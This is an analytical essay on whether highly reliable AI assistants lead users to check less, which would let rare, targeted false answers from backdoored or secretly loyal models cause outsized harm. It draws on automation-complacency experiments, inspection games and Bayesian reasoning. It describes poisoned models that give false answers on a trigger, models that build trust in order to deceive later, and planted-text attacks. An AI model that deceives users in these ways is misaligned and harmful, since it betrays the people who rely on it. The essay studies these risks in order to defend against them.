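# Near-perfect reliability and the danger of rare, targeted manipulation by AI assistants

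## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Much of the public worry about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is about how many mistakes they make. A different worry is that people have little reason to check an assistant that is almost always right, so a rare false answer, placed where it matters most, could do more damage than ordinary mistakes do. This argument combines two areas of research that developed separately. One, which goes back to cockpits and control rooms, studies how people supervise machines that usually work. The other, from computer security, studies AI models that behave normally except under hidden conditions.

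In a hypothetical case, the treasurer of a small charity asks an AI assistant thirty questions a day about tax rules, contracts and spreadsheet formulas. After a year she has several thousand answers, and the few she checked were all correct. She then asks which of two firms should manage the charity's reserves. One firm has found a way to make the assistant favour it, so the assistant recommends that firm and gives its exit fee as 1%, when the fee in the contract is 5%. The treasurer signs without reading the fee schedule.

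The same wrong figure could have been an ordinary error, meaning a mistake nobody intended. Ordinary errors do cluster, on obscure topics for example, but they aren't aimed at anyone. The assistant could as easily have overstated the fee or made a mistake about postage. Targeted corruption is a false or slanted answer given only to certain people, on certain topics or at certain times, in someone's interest or toward a goal the user does not share. The two look identical to the treasurer. An assistant's reliability is the share of its answers that are correct in ordinary use. It gives a fair idea of how much ordinary error to expect but almost no idea of how much corruption, because whoever corrupts the answers picks the ones where a falsehood serves their purpose.

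Such an answer could arise because a developer sold favourable treatment, an attacker tampered with the model's training, or the model picked up a goal in training that nobody chose. Some attacks require no access to the model. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes one that works through text planted where the assistant will read it.

### Two kinds of trust

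*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant, or the company that makes it, has the skills to do what people expect of it. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its maker acts in line with the user's values and interests. In the paper's example, a person thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, when it is designed to favor airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Such an assistant may be very good at booking holidays without putting the user's interests first.

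Manzini and colleagues also separate trust from reliance. To rely on something is to predict its behaviour from its past performance, without considering motives. Trust, in the philosophical sense, includes an expectation of goodwill or commitment. They concede that a machine has no goodwill to withdraw, but the people who build it have their own interests, and users can rarely see what a system is optimised for.

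A long run of correct answers is therefore good evidence of competence but poor evidence of alignment, because an assistant that favours one fund manager will still get the tax questions right. People can easily let confidence in an assistant's competence become confidence in its alignment, and they seem bad at telling afterwards which of the two has failed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI advisor instructed to argue for assigned answers, some of them false. Students whose advisor had been wrong in each of the first four conversations noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

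One response is to make alignment a legal duty. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* argues that the law should treat developers and deployers of AI agents as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interest without hidden conflicts.

### The four links

For the claim to hold in full, four things have to be true together:

1. Rising reliability lowers scrutiny, the effort a user spends checking an answer before acting on it.
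2. Lower scrutiny, combined with the rarity of false answers, makes a false answer likelier to pass.
3. A model can corrupt selected answers without lowering its measured reliability.
4. Such answers change what people do.

Parts of the claim could still be true if a step in this chain is false. For example, if people never checked answers in the first place, corrupted answers would still get through, but better reliability would not be the cause.

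Researchers have long found that people scrutinize machines less when the machines are reliable. This takes two forms. Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of a machine that usually works, as when a pilot stops cross-checking an instrument. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to miss problems the machine failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and found them in novices and experts alike. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, as they normally do for anyone using an assistant at work. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

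*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) treats copying an assistant that has always been right as a sensible policy, and cites evidence that people check an automated aid more after they have seen it err. Studies of this link measure how checking changes with a machine's reliability, in the laboratory or in records of real use.

Even people who check can miss errors because the errors are rare. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection over time when someone watches for rare signals. For example, a radar operator catches fewer blips late in a shift than early on. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a baggage screener who almost never sees a knife is more likely to miss one. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same reasoning to people who review AI output, arguing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less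 and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. Naito is discussing ordinary errors, and a planted falsehood might be even harder to catch because its author can make it plausible. However, the classic experiments tested people whose whole job was to watch, and the treasurer was never on watch, so how far the results apply is an open question.

The requirement that measured reliability stay intact comes from computer security. A trigger is the condition under which a model's hidden behaviour appears, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name. Somebody has trained a backdoored or "sleeper" model to behave normally except when the trigger is present. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) opens with a fictional example set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular coding assistant. The assistant then writes exploitable bugs only where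 it detects signs of an American software project. It writes so few that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code, and nobody notices for nine months.

An attacker can corrupt rare answers with almost no effect on an assistant's overall reliability. If an assistant is right 99.9% of the time and someone corrupts one answer in every hundred thousand, its reliability falls to 99.899%. Researchers gather evidence on whether auditors can detect such manipulation by deliberately building models that contain it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes one such test, using a model that favoured one politician under narrow conditions.

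A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts such loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely they act. At one extreme, a password triggers a single fixed output, which is just a backdoor. At the other, the model looks for a chance to help its patron in every conversation and chooses how to do it. A related position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, uses a looser definition that requires only that the model's outputs advance someone's interests and that nobody has disclosed this. This difference matters for cases like xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behavior unintended, and if that is right, it was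 not a secret loyalty under the stricter definition.

Lastly, a false answer that nobody catches may still have no effect, and this depends a good deal on the kind of falsehood. If the treasurer believes the exit fee is 1%, the decision more or less follows. A slanted account of a political question has to change an attitude first, which can be hard. The evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and from recorded incidents, and results from one subject may not hold in another. Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether AI could manipulate people harmfully and found that it was least effective on health topics and that success in one domain did not predict success in another.

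### What the harm has to exceed

Even if all four links hold, a more reliable assistant could still leave its users better off, because it makes fewer ordinary errors. The claim is true only if the added harm from corruption is larger than that benefit.

Naito writes the number of errors a reviewer misses as *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the chance that an output contains an error and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it. In a hypothetical example, a user asks 10,000 questions a year, and the assistant improves from 98% to 99.9% reliable, so errors fall from 200 to 10. The user then checks less carefully and catches only 10% of errors, down from 70%. Undetected errors still fall from 60 to 9. If each undetected error costs $50, the user saves $2,550 a year.

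If the user also receives one corrupted answer a year, as hard to catch as the rest, its chance of getting through has risen from 30% to 90%. This raises the expected loss by 0.6 times the cost of that answer. The improvement in reliability leaves the user worse off only if the answer costs more than $4,250. If the user receives a corrupted answer once in a thousand years, the threshold is $4.25 million.

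The claim therefore depends heavily on how often someone corrupts an answer and how much harm that answer could do. It could be true for the treasurer but not for someone who mostly asks for recipes. A weaker version of the claim is that targeted corruption causes most of the harm that remains once ordinary errors are rare. In the same example, a single corrupted answer a year costing more than $500 would make this version true, and the user may still be far better off than before.

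Both the frequency of manipulation and the stakes will change as assistants improve. Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to try harder as AI systems grow more capable and governments use them for more. Corrupting AI systems also scales in a way that bribing individual advisers does not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy, points out that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. However, the benefit of fewer ordinary errors also grows with the number of users, so scale alone does not determine whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

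### Who has made the claim

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), by three legal scholars, is the fullest published statement of the claim. It describes an "accuracy paradox" in which, as measured accuracy rises, users assume that a given answer is right because most answers are, and so verify less. Even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% then becomes a serious problem in law or medicine, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong. The paper argues that the same over-trust exposes users to personalised manipulation, particularly if they have shared personal details over many conversations. It also warns that accuracy can be a "smokescreen" for a model that behaves well in tests but pursues other ends.

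Most of the pieces are there, though the fit with the claim is loose. The manipulation that worries Li and colleagues most consists of answers that are slanted without being false, such as a product recommendation that reads like neutral advice. They hold that it can arise from a system's design and training with nobody intending it, so a deliberate attacker is optional. "Accuracy" also shifts its meaning in places, from being correct to sounding fluent and confident, and those two could affect users quite differently. The argument is conceptual and comes with no experiment. They do not object to making models more accurate, only to regulators treating accuracy as enough. (*Verification Learning Theory* also uses the phrase "accuracy paradox", for the separate idea that people may learn less from an assistant that is never wrong.)

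Others have stated parts of this claim. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that a system competent enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous than one that fails visibly. They use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should, and suggest that severe failures may be too rare to close it. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and it covers failures of all kinds. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that even a perfectly accurate assistant could get past people's defences, because its fluency and helpfulness take it no effort and so don't provide the information they would in a person. Maynard explicitly leaves out deliberate manipulation.

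No study appears to have tested all four links together. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which an AI teammate learned when to mislead teams of students. But the AI was only 75% accurate to begin with, and the students' trust fell as they saw it fail.

Jones and colleagues came closest. In their first experiment, each student had five short conversations with the advisor and learned the right answer after each one. When the advisor had been right in all of the first four conversations and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded the student in 96% of 24 trials. When it had been right in only two, it persuaded the student in 71% of 21 trials. For the last conversation, the researchers used a question the student had been unsure about, which will have raised both percentages. A better record did seem to make students more likely to accept a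 false answer.

The advisor with the perfect record had already won 80% of its disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. In the versions of the experiment where students never learned the right answers, a good record gave the advisor no advantage. Trust began high and fell only when people saw mistakes. This suggests that users of a near-perfect assistant stay trusting mainly because they never have a reason to become cautious, and less because its record wears down caution they already had. The experiment covered only five conversations, so it cannot show what happens after thousands. Nobody in it lost money, and nobody timed a lie to gain from it.

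## When checking pays and what a good record proves

Checking takes time, so a user who stops checking a good assistant isn't necessarily making a mistake. It depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm a wrong answer does and how long a check takes. Simple arithmetic on these three quantities can produce a case in which a more reliable assistant leaves its user worse off, and it also provides the best reply to that case.

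### The checking rule

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, it saves *pL* on average, so it is worth making when *pL* is greater than *c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. A check that finds only half of all errors saves half as much, so the threshold for *p* doubles to 2*c*/*L*.

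Suppose a check costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $500. (All the figures in these worked examples are illustrative.) Checking is worthwhile when the assistant's error rate is above 2/500, or 0.4%. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, an unchecked answer loses $5 on average, so the user checks everything and pays $2 an answer. If the assistant is wrong 0.1% of the time, an unchecked answer loses only $0.50 on average, so the user checks nothing. The user is then $1.50 an answer better off, even though one error in every thousand answers now gets through instead of none.

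Suppose someone also corrupts one answer in 10,000, picking answers with $50,000 at stake. A user who checks every answer loses nothing extra, but one who checks none loses another $5 per answer on average.

| Average cost per answer | 1% error, user checks everything | 0.1% error, user checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | $2.00 | $0 |
| Ordinary errors | $0 | $0.50 |
| Corrupted answers | $0 | $5.00 |
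| Total | $2.00 | $5.50 |

The more reliable assistant is now the much worse choice. The break-even stake is $15,000, because one corrupted answer in 10,000 then costs the user an average of $1.50 per answer, which is what the user saved by switching.

The harm here depends on the user not knowing about the corruption and so misjudging the error rate. A user who knew would compare $5.50 with $2 and go back to checking everything, which caps the cost at $2 with either assistant. Better reliability therefore can't leave a fully informed user worse off, at least while checks work and their price stays the same.

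### Checking by stakes

The example also assumes that the user gives a $50,000 decision the same attention as a $5 one. People don't usually do that, and the checking rule doesn't require it. With $50,000 at stake, a $2 check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 25,000. A user who believes that the assistant is wrong 0.1% of the time would expect to lose $50 by skipping that check, 25 times what it costs. Such a user would check the one answer in 10,000 that matters, catch the corruption and keep nearly all of the $1.50 saving.

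This is a good reply. It means the treasurer should have read the fee schedule however well the assistant had answered tax questions, and she didn't need a theory of manipulation to see why. The danger remains only if something stops people from checking more carefully when the stakes are higher.

People may not be able to tell how much is at stake in an answer. The choice of a fund manager is obviously important, but a spreadsheet formula or a line of code may look trivial and later turn out to matter a great deal. An attacker who can choose which answers to manipulate will prefer those whose importance is hard to see.

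Another is habit, since deciding whether an answer deserves a check takes some work, and the treasurer would have to do it thirty times a day. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who plan for different contingencies but can process only limited information. They end up unprepared for a situation when it is improbable, when the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times, and when each person has more reason to prepare if others do. The first two conditions fit a corrupted answer well, since accepting the assistant's word is right nearly every time and doesn't help the user work out what to do in the exception. The third fits less clearly, because a user may well feel less need to check if other people are checking.

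The user may also believe that the assistant is wrong less than once in 25,000 answers, but personal experience could hardly justify this. A run of *n* correct answers supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*. To get below 1 in 25,000, the user would have to check 75,000 answers and find them all correct, which would take nearly seven years at thirty a day. The questions would also have to be of the same sort, and the treasurer's were not.

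Finally, important answers are often expensive to check. If the treasurer had to pay an independent adviser $1,000 to verify the recommendation, checking a $50,000 decision would be worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeded 2%. Someone who believed the error rate was 0.1% would reasonably skip the check. But suppose one question in a thousand has $50,000 riding on it, and the assistant corrupts a tenth of its answers to those questions and no others. With ordinary errors at 0.1%, it is still 99.89% reliable overall, but the average loss from skipping the adviser on one of those questions is about $5,000, not the $50 the user would estimate.

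### Moray's objection

Under the checking rule, a user who stops checking routine answers from a reliable assistant has done nothing wrong. Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise machines, raised the same point as an objection to the idea of automation complacency. An operator has many instruments to watch and can look at only one at a time, so the sensible policy is to look at each as often as its failure rate and the harm from a missed failure justify. That means looking rarely at an instrument that hardly ever fails. Someone who follows this policy perfectly will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove negligence. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki as writing in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

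To show that an operator is complacent, then, one has to work out the best possible schedule and show that the operator looks less often than that. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for a flight simulation with one automated task. When the researchers applied their model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people monitored constantly reliable automation less efficiently than they could have. However, these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The study only partly supports Moray, because the best schedule in its model was the same however reliable the automation was. The best schedule seems to depend a good deal on how the modeller assigns the costs.

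Moray's argument works for random faults because they occur regardless of where the operator is looking. A fuel gauge is no more likely to fail when the pilot looks away. Someone who checks one reading in a hundred will catch about one fault in a hundred, and the checked readings will be representative of the unchecked ones.

An attacker who chooses which answers to corrupt can break both of these connections. If the treasurer checks tax questions and never checks recommendations, the attacker can leave the tax answers alone, and her checks will keep finding nothing wrong. The attacker will also choose answers where the loss is larger than average. Moray is still right that it is unfair to call the treasurer "complacent", because her policy is reasonable for the kind of fault she has in mind. But it is the wrong policy if somebody is choosing the faults, and finding the right one requires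 game theory.

### The inspection game

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent as a fixed risk, like the weather to someone alone on an island. A driver who asks "what are my chances of being caught speeding?" makes this mistake, since the police adjust their patrols to how people drive. The worked example above has the same flaw, because it fixes corruption at one answer in 10,000 whatever the user does.

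Economists and political scientists study such conflicts with the inspection game, in which one side can break a rule and the other can pay to look. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard version:

- A citizen gains *g* from a crime and pays a penalty *P* if an inspector looks. The penalty is larger than the gain.
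- An inspector pays *k* to look and earns a reward *r* for finding a crime. The reward is larger than the cost.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always looks, the citizen behaves, so looking wastes money. If the inspector never looks, the citizen offends, so the inspector would gain by looking. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If the citizen offends with probability *x*, the inspector expects *xr* − *k* from looking and nothing from not looking, and is indifferent when *x* = *k*/*r*. If the inspector looks with probability *y*, the citizen expects *g* − *yP* from offending, and is indifferent when *y* = *g*/*P*.

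The user of an assistant is in the inspector's position, with the avoided loss *L* as the reward and *c* as the cost of checking. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses an even closer version, in which the inspector suffers a loss whenever a violation goes uninspected. The user also has to worry about ordinary errors. If these occur at rate *e* and deliberate ones at rate *q*, and both cause the same loss *L*, the user is indifferent to checking when *e* + *q* = *c*/*L*. The attacker can therefore introduce errors at a rate of up to *c*/*L* − *e* without making it worthwhile for the user to check.

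With the $2 check and the $500 loss, ordinary and deliberate errors together come to 0.4% of answers. If ordinary errors make up 0.3%, the attacker can add deliberate errors at a rate of 0.1%. If ordinary errors fall to 0.1%, the attacker can add 0.3%, and if they vanish, the full 0.4%. Above 0.4% ordinary error, the user checks everything and no corrupted answer gets through. Below that rate, any drop in ordinary errors lets the attacker add an equal number of deliberate ones, and the user's average cost stays at $2 an answer. If deliberate errors cost $50,000 each instead of $500, the attacker can add far fewer of them, about 3 in 100,000 when ordinary error is 0.1%, but the user's average cost is still $2 an answer.

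So in this game a better assistant leaves the user no better or worse off. This result is gloomier than the worked example's in one respect, because this user knows exactly what the attacker is doing.

The game also gives a different checking rate from Moray's. The equilibrium rate is *g*/*P*, which depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose, not on the assistant's reliability. If a fund manager would gain $45,000 from a false recommendation and lose $900,000 in fines and business if someone exposed it, users need to check one answer in twenty, even if ordinary errors disappear.

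These results require several assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for AI assistants:

- *The attacker can adjust.* A company that sells recommendations can corrupt more answers when users relax. Someone who put a backdoor into a model during training may not be able to change it afterwards, and then the fixed risk in the worked example is a better description after all.
- *The user knows the overall error rate.* In practice users would learn of an increase in corruption only through a scandal or a loss, possibly years later.
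- *Exposure is costly.* An anonymous person who plants text on a web page may face no penalty. Even an identifiable company may escape, because a false answer that somebody catches looks just like an ordinary error.
- *Checks always work and cost the same for every answer.* If checks sometimes miss a well-made falsehood, each one is worth less to the user and deters the attacker less.

Researchers have also long disputed the equilibrium itself. Since the rate of crime is *k*/*r*, heavier penalties don't reduce crime and only allow inspectors to look less often. Ishikawa and Fontanari regard this as a paradox. Instead of assuming that people calculate the right probabilities, they model citizens and inspectors who copy peers who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection then circle around the equilibrium without settling there. When crime is rare, inspectors stop inspecting,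 so crime rises and inspection resumes. In small populations, chance eventually pushes the system to an extreme, and heavy penalties make it more likely that crime dies out.

One of their findings resembles the claim about AI. When inspectors are very few compared with citizens, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. Crime dies out if it begins above *k*/*r*, but if it begins below that level, everyone ends up a criminal. The equations suggest that this happens because inspecting isn't worthwhile while crime is rare, so such a small group of inspectors can stop entirely before crime has grown enough to bring them back. Users of assistants are numerous and greatly outnumber attackers, so the finding fits professional auditors of AI models better than it fits the treasurer.

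*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) offers a more hopeful result for people who can make only a limited number of checks. It builds on a game devised by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods while the other side counts the visits and waits for a chance to cheat. The inspector does best by choosing at random in each period whether to visit. If the inspector can commit to this plan in advance and the other side believes it, the other side obeys the law as long as any visits remain. A user who checks one answer in twenty at random is therefore in a stronger position than one who checks the same number in a pattern. But an individual user can't easily announce such a policy to an unknown attacker.

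### What a clean record proves

In the inspection game, the user is assumed to know how much corruption to expect. The treasurer has only the assistant's record, which is spotless as far as she can tell. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that record should reassure her. She multiplies her prior odds that the model is corrupted by the probability that a corrupted model would produce this record, divided by the probability that an honest one would.

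Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is a sleeper, which answers falsely whenever its trigger appears and correctly otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an honest model never errs. If the trigger appears in a fraction *f* of uses, the chance that a sleeper gives *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*fn*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The results after 10,000 good answers are as follows.

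| How often the trigger appears | Chance that a sleeper would have this record | Chance that the model is a sleeper |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | 0.0045% | About 1 in 2 million |
| Once in 10,000 uses | 37% | 0.37% |
| Once in a million uses | 99% | 0.99% |

The same record nearly rules out a sleeper with a common trigger but provides almost no evidence against one with a rare trigger. As a rough guide, a record becomes informative once it is long enough for the trigger to have appeared at least once. For the one-in-a-million trigger, reducing the chance of a sleeper from 1% to 0.1% would take about 2.3 million good answers, or 210 years at the treasurer's rate of thirty a day.

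Even this overstates what her record shows, because only verified answers count. An answer she accepted without checking would have seemed fine whether it was true or false. If she verified 50 answers out of 10,000, the chance of a sleeper falls only from 1% to 0.95%, even for the one-in-a-thousand trigger.

The calculation also depends on the trigger appearing at random. If the trigger is a date next year, good answers this year are not evidence against it, however many she gets. The same is true if the trigger is a different customer's name or a larger sum of money than she has yet asked about.

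Pooling checks across users can help, because a popular assistant answers a huge number of questions. Checking 100 million answers would almost certainly reveal a trigger that occurs once in a million. This works if the trigger could appear in anyone's conversation and people report what they find, but not if the trigger only ever fits one charity.

### Building trust in order to exploit it

A sleeper with a fixed trigger behaves well until the trigger appears, without trying to look trustworthy. Economists have studied the harder case, where someone behaves well on purpose in order to cheat later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a person who depends on someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. A friend will be accurate because the two have the same interests. An enemy also has reason to be accurate for a while, because being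 believed makes a later deception more effective. The controllers of wartime double agents fed their opponents true reports for the same reason.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a numerical example that shows the reasoning from both sides. Each year for five years, a board must choose between two candidates for a post. One is a safe choice, always worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that he shares its aims. If he doesn't, he gives something up each year he follows the board's policy, but he also earns more when he has the post.

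For a single year, the board would pick the safe candidate, since the risky one is worth only a third on average. Over five years, in one equilibrium, the board appoints the risky candidate, and he follows its policy for the first three years whatever his real aims. If he is disloyal, he cheats with probability one half in the fourth year and for certain in the fifth, if he still has the post.

After three years of perfect service, the board should still put the probability that he is loyal at one third, because a disloyal man would have behaved identically in those years. A fourth perfect year raises that probability to one half, because a disloyal man might have cheated then.

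The board can still expect a total of about 4.2 over the five years, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate, and Salonen and Wiberg remark that it is better off not knowing who he is. An assistant with a hidden loyalty could likewise be very useful to its users for years. But the board knows which year is the last and becomes wary in time, whereas the treasurer doesn't know which question matters to the attacker.

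There is another difference from human cheats, which I think makes the AI case worse. → A

 human adviser who cheats a client in a small town soon loses the other clients. An assistant can mislead one charity while it goes on serving millions of other people well, so whoever corrupted it can cash in on its reputation without using that reputation up.

We also can't safely assume that any provider is a friend in Sobel's sense. Pei analyses a trust game in which every type of seller would gain by cheating, and buyers who can see all past outcomes trust the seller only when the chance of good service is above a cutoff. A company that could always earn a little more by tilting its assistant's recommendations may be closer to Pei's sellers than to Sobel's friend.

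*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose information is imperfect, and its result counts against the claim. Because even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, the public can't tell a lie from a mistake, so a dishonest guru can manipulate prices repeatedly. An assistant that makes very few honest mistakes would have very little of this cover for its lies.

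Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has corrupted an assistant so that it gives one extra false answer in every thousand. If its ordinary error rate is 2%, finding a false answer should raise the estimated chance of corruption only to 1.05%. If its ordinary error rate is 1 in 10,000, the same discovery should raise it to 10%. High reliability makes people less likely to find a false answer, but it makes any false answer they do find much stronger evidence of corruption. Which effect is larger depends on whether the people who find a false answer investigate it or attribute it to the well-known tendency of AI models to make things up.

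### Whether a less reliable assistant could be better

If reliability makes people careless, an organisation might do better with a worse assistant. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this happens. In their model, an employee and an AI can both look for a good project for an employer. The AI succeeds with probability *E*. The employee's chance of success depends on effort, which is tiring. When the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so effort falls as *E* rises. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

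With a simple cost of effort, the employee's chance of success is 1 − *E*. The employer's payoff is then *E* + *α*(1 − *E*)², where the employer values their favourite project at 1 and the project the employee would pick at *α*. If *α* is 0.8, the employer gets 0.80 with no AI. An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time lowers this to 0.69, because the employee reduces their effort by more than the AI contributes. The payoff returns to 0.80 only when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, then rises steadily, reaching 0.99 when the AI succeeds 99% of the time.

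In this model, a mediocre AI can be worse than none. Athey and colleagues say that the employer would use a perfect AI and give it the final say. Their result gives no reason to hold back an assistant that is already nearly perfect.

When the AI in the basic model fails, it finds nothing, so the employee knows to step in. In an extension, the AI sometimes recommends a project that is worse for both the employee and the employer. If the employee has the final say, this bias can help the employer, because the employee works harder to avoid relying on the AI. But the employee works harder only if they know about the bias. Targeted corruption is a bias they don't know about, so it causes harm without prompting the extra effort.

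People may reduce their effort less than the theory suggests. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, aided by an AI's estimate of the probability. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of the better information. This contrasts with the results of Athey and colleagues and with a later model and experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. People also gave the AI too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it, and they didn't mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

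Agarwal and colleagues found that the most accurate arrangement was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and pass only uncertain cases to people. This makes sense for their AI because its estimates were calibrated, meaning statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true about 90% of the time. But someone planting a falsehood would make sure the AI was confident about it, so under this arrangement no person would ever see it.

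## Laboratory studies of monitoring reliable machines and finding rare faults

Psychologists have measured how carefully people check, first with radar operators and later with pilots. Their experiments suggest that many lapses aren't chosen, whereas the models of checking assume that people choose how carefully to look. In some experiments people supervise an automated system that occasionally fails, and in others they search, without automation, for something that is rarely there.

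### Supervising a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

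After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some people in the constant condition had automation that was consistently poor, so the comparison is more about steadiness than quality. An assistant that is right 99.9% of the time has little room to vary, so its users are effectively in the constant condition. But the experiment doesn't show that people become less careful when an assistant improves from 98% to 99.9%.

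Other researchers compared levels of reliability directly. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) describes a similar flight task with automation that was either 50% or 90% reliable over three half-hour trials, and people monitored the 90% version less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to complacency, cites an earlier experiment with the same pattern. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand. People seem to watch a task less closely when a machine does it, even an unreliable one, and their attention seems to drop further as the machine gets more reliable.

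Even 90% reliability is well below the near-perfect reliability at issue here. A treasurer who asked thirty questions a day would get about three wrong answers a day at 90%, and about one a month at 99.9%. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested something closer to the second case by giving people a single automation failure to find. People were more likely to miss it late in a session than early.

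Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse on displays that took more thought to read. The research grew out of Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which ranks display complexity among the most important influences on performance.

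The effect of experience matters most for the treasurer, since people normally get better at a task with practice. But three sessions are far less experience than a year of daily use, and the decline could level off well before then.

It is less clear that trust causes the decline. Bailey found that as reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring fell, and that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it less well. Yet in the 2018 experiment, reliability had a clear effect and trust had very little. High reliability may produce both trust and inattention without one causing the other. If so, users who call themselves sceptical of AI may check it no more carefully than anyone else.

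These results depend on people having something else to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that found complacency in experts as well as novices, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention among competing tasks. That division depends on the person, the situation and the machine. The review also found automation bias in teams, so a second signature on the treasurer's contract would not necessarily have helped.

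In the laboratory, high reliability was harmless only when participants did nothing except monitor, and few users of AI assistants do only that. As Moray's objection implies, it may be quite sensible for people to attend to the task that needs attention, but they still miss the failure.

In the first study reported in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), people took repeated drives in a reliable partly automated car, which then failed at the end of the last drive. Of the 22 drivers, 19 reacted late, intervening only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were over the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the 22 drivers hit the obstacle. The drivers' trust had risen a little over the early drives and then levelled off. These figures alone don't show how much of the delay came from the car's good record.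 The other 20 drivers avoided the obstacle, but they could see it through the windscreen, whereas someone given a wrong exit fee has no such warning.

People may also notice when a machine gets worse overall. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people inspected phone screens for scratches with the help of automation whose reliability dropped. It estimates how far reliability must fall before a person has an even chance of reporting a failure. This measure is useful for a machine that is wearing out, but it offers little protection against corruption too rare to affect overall reliability.

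### The effect of seeing one failure

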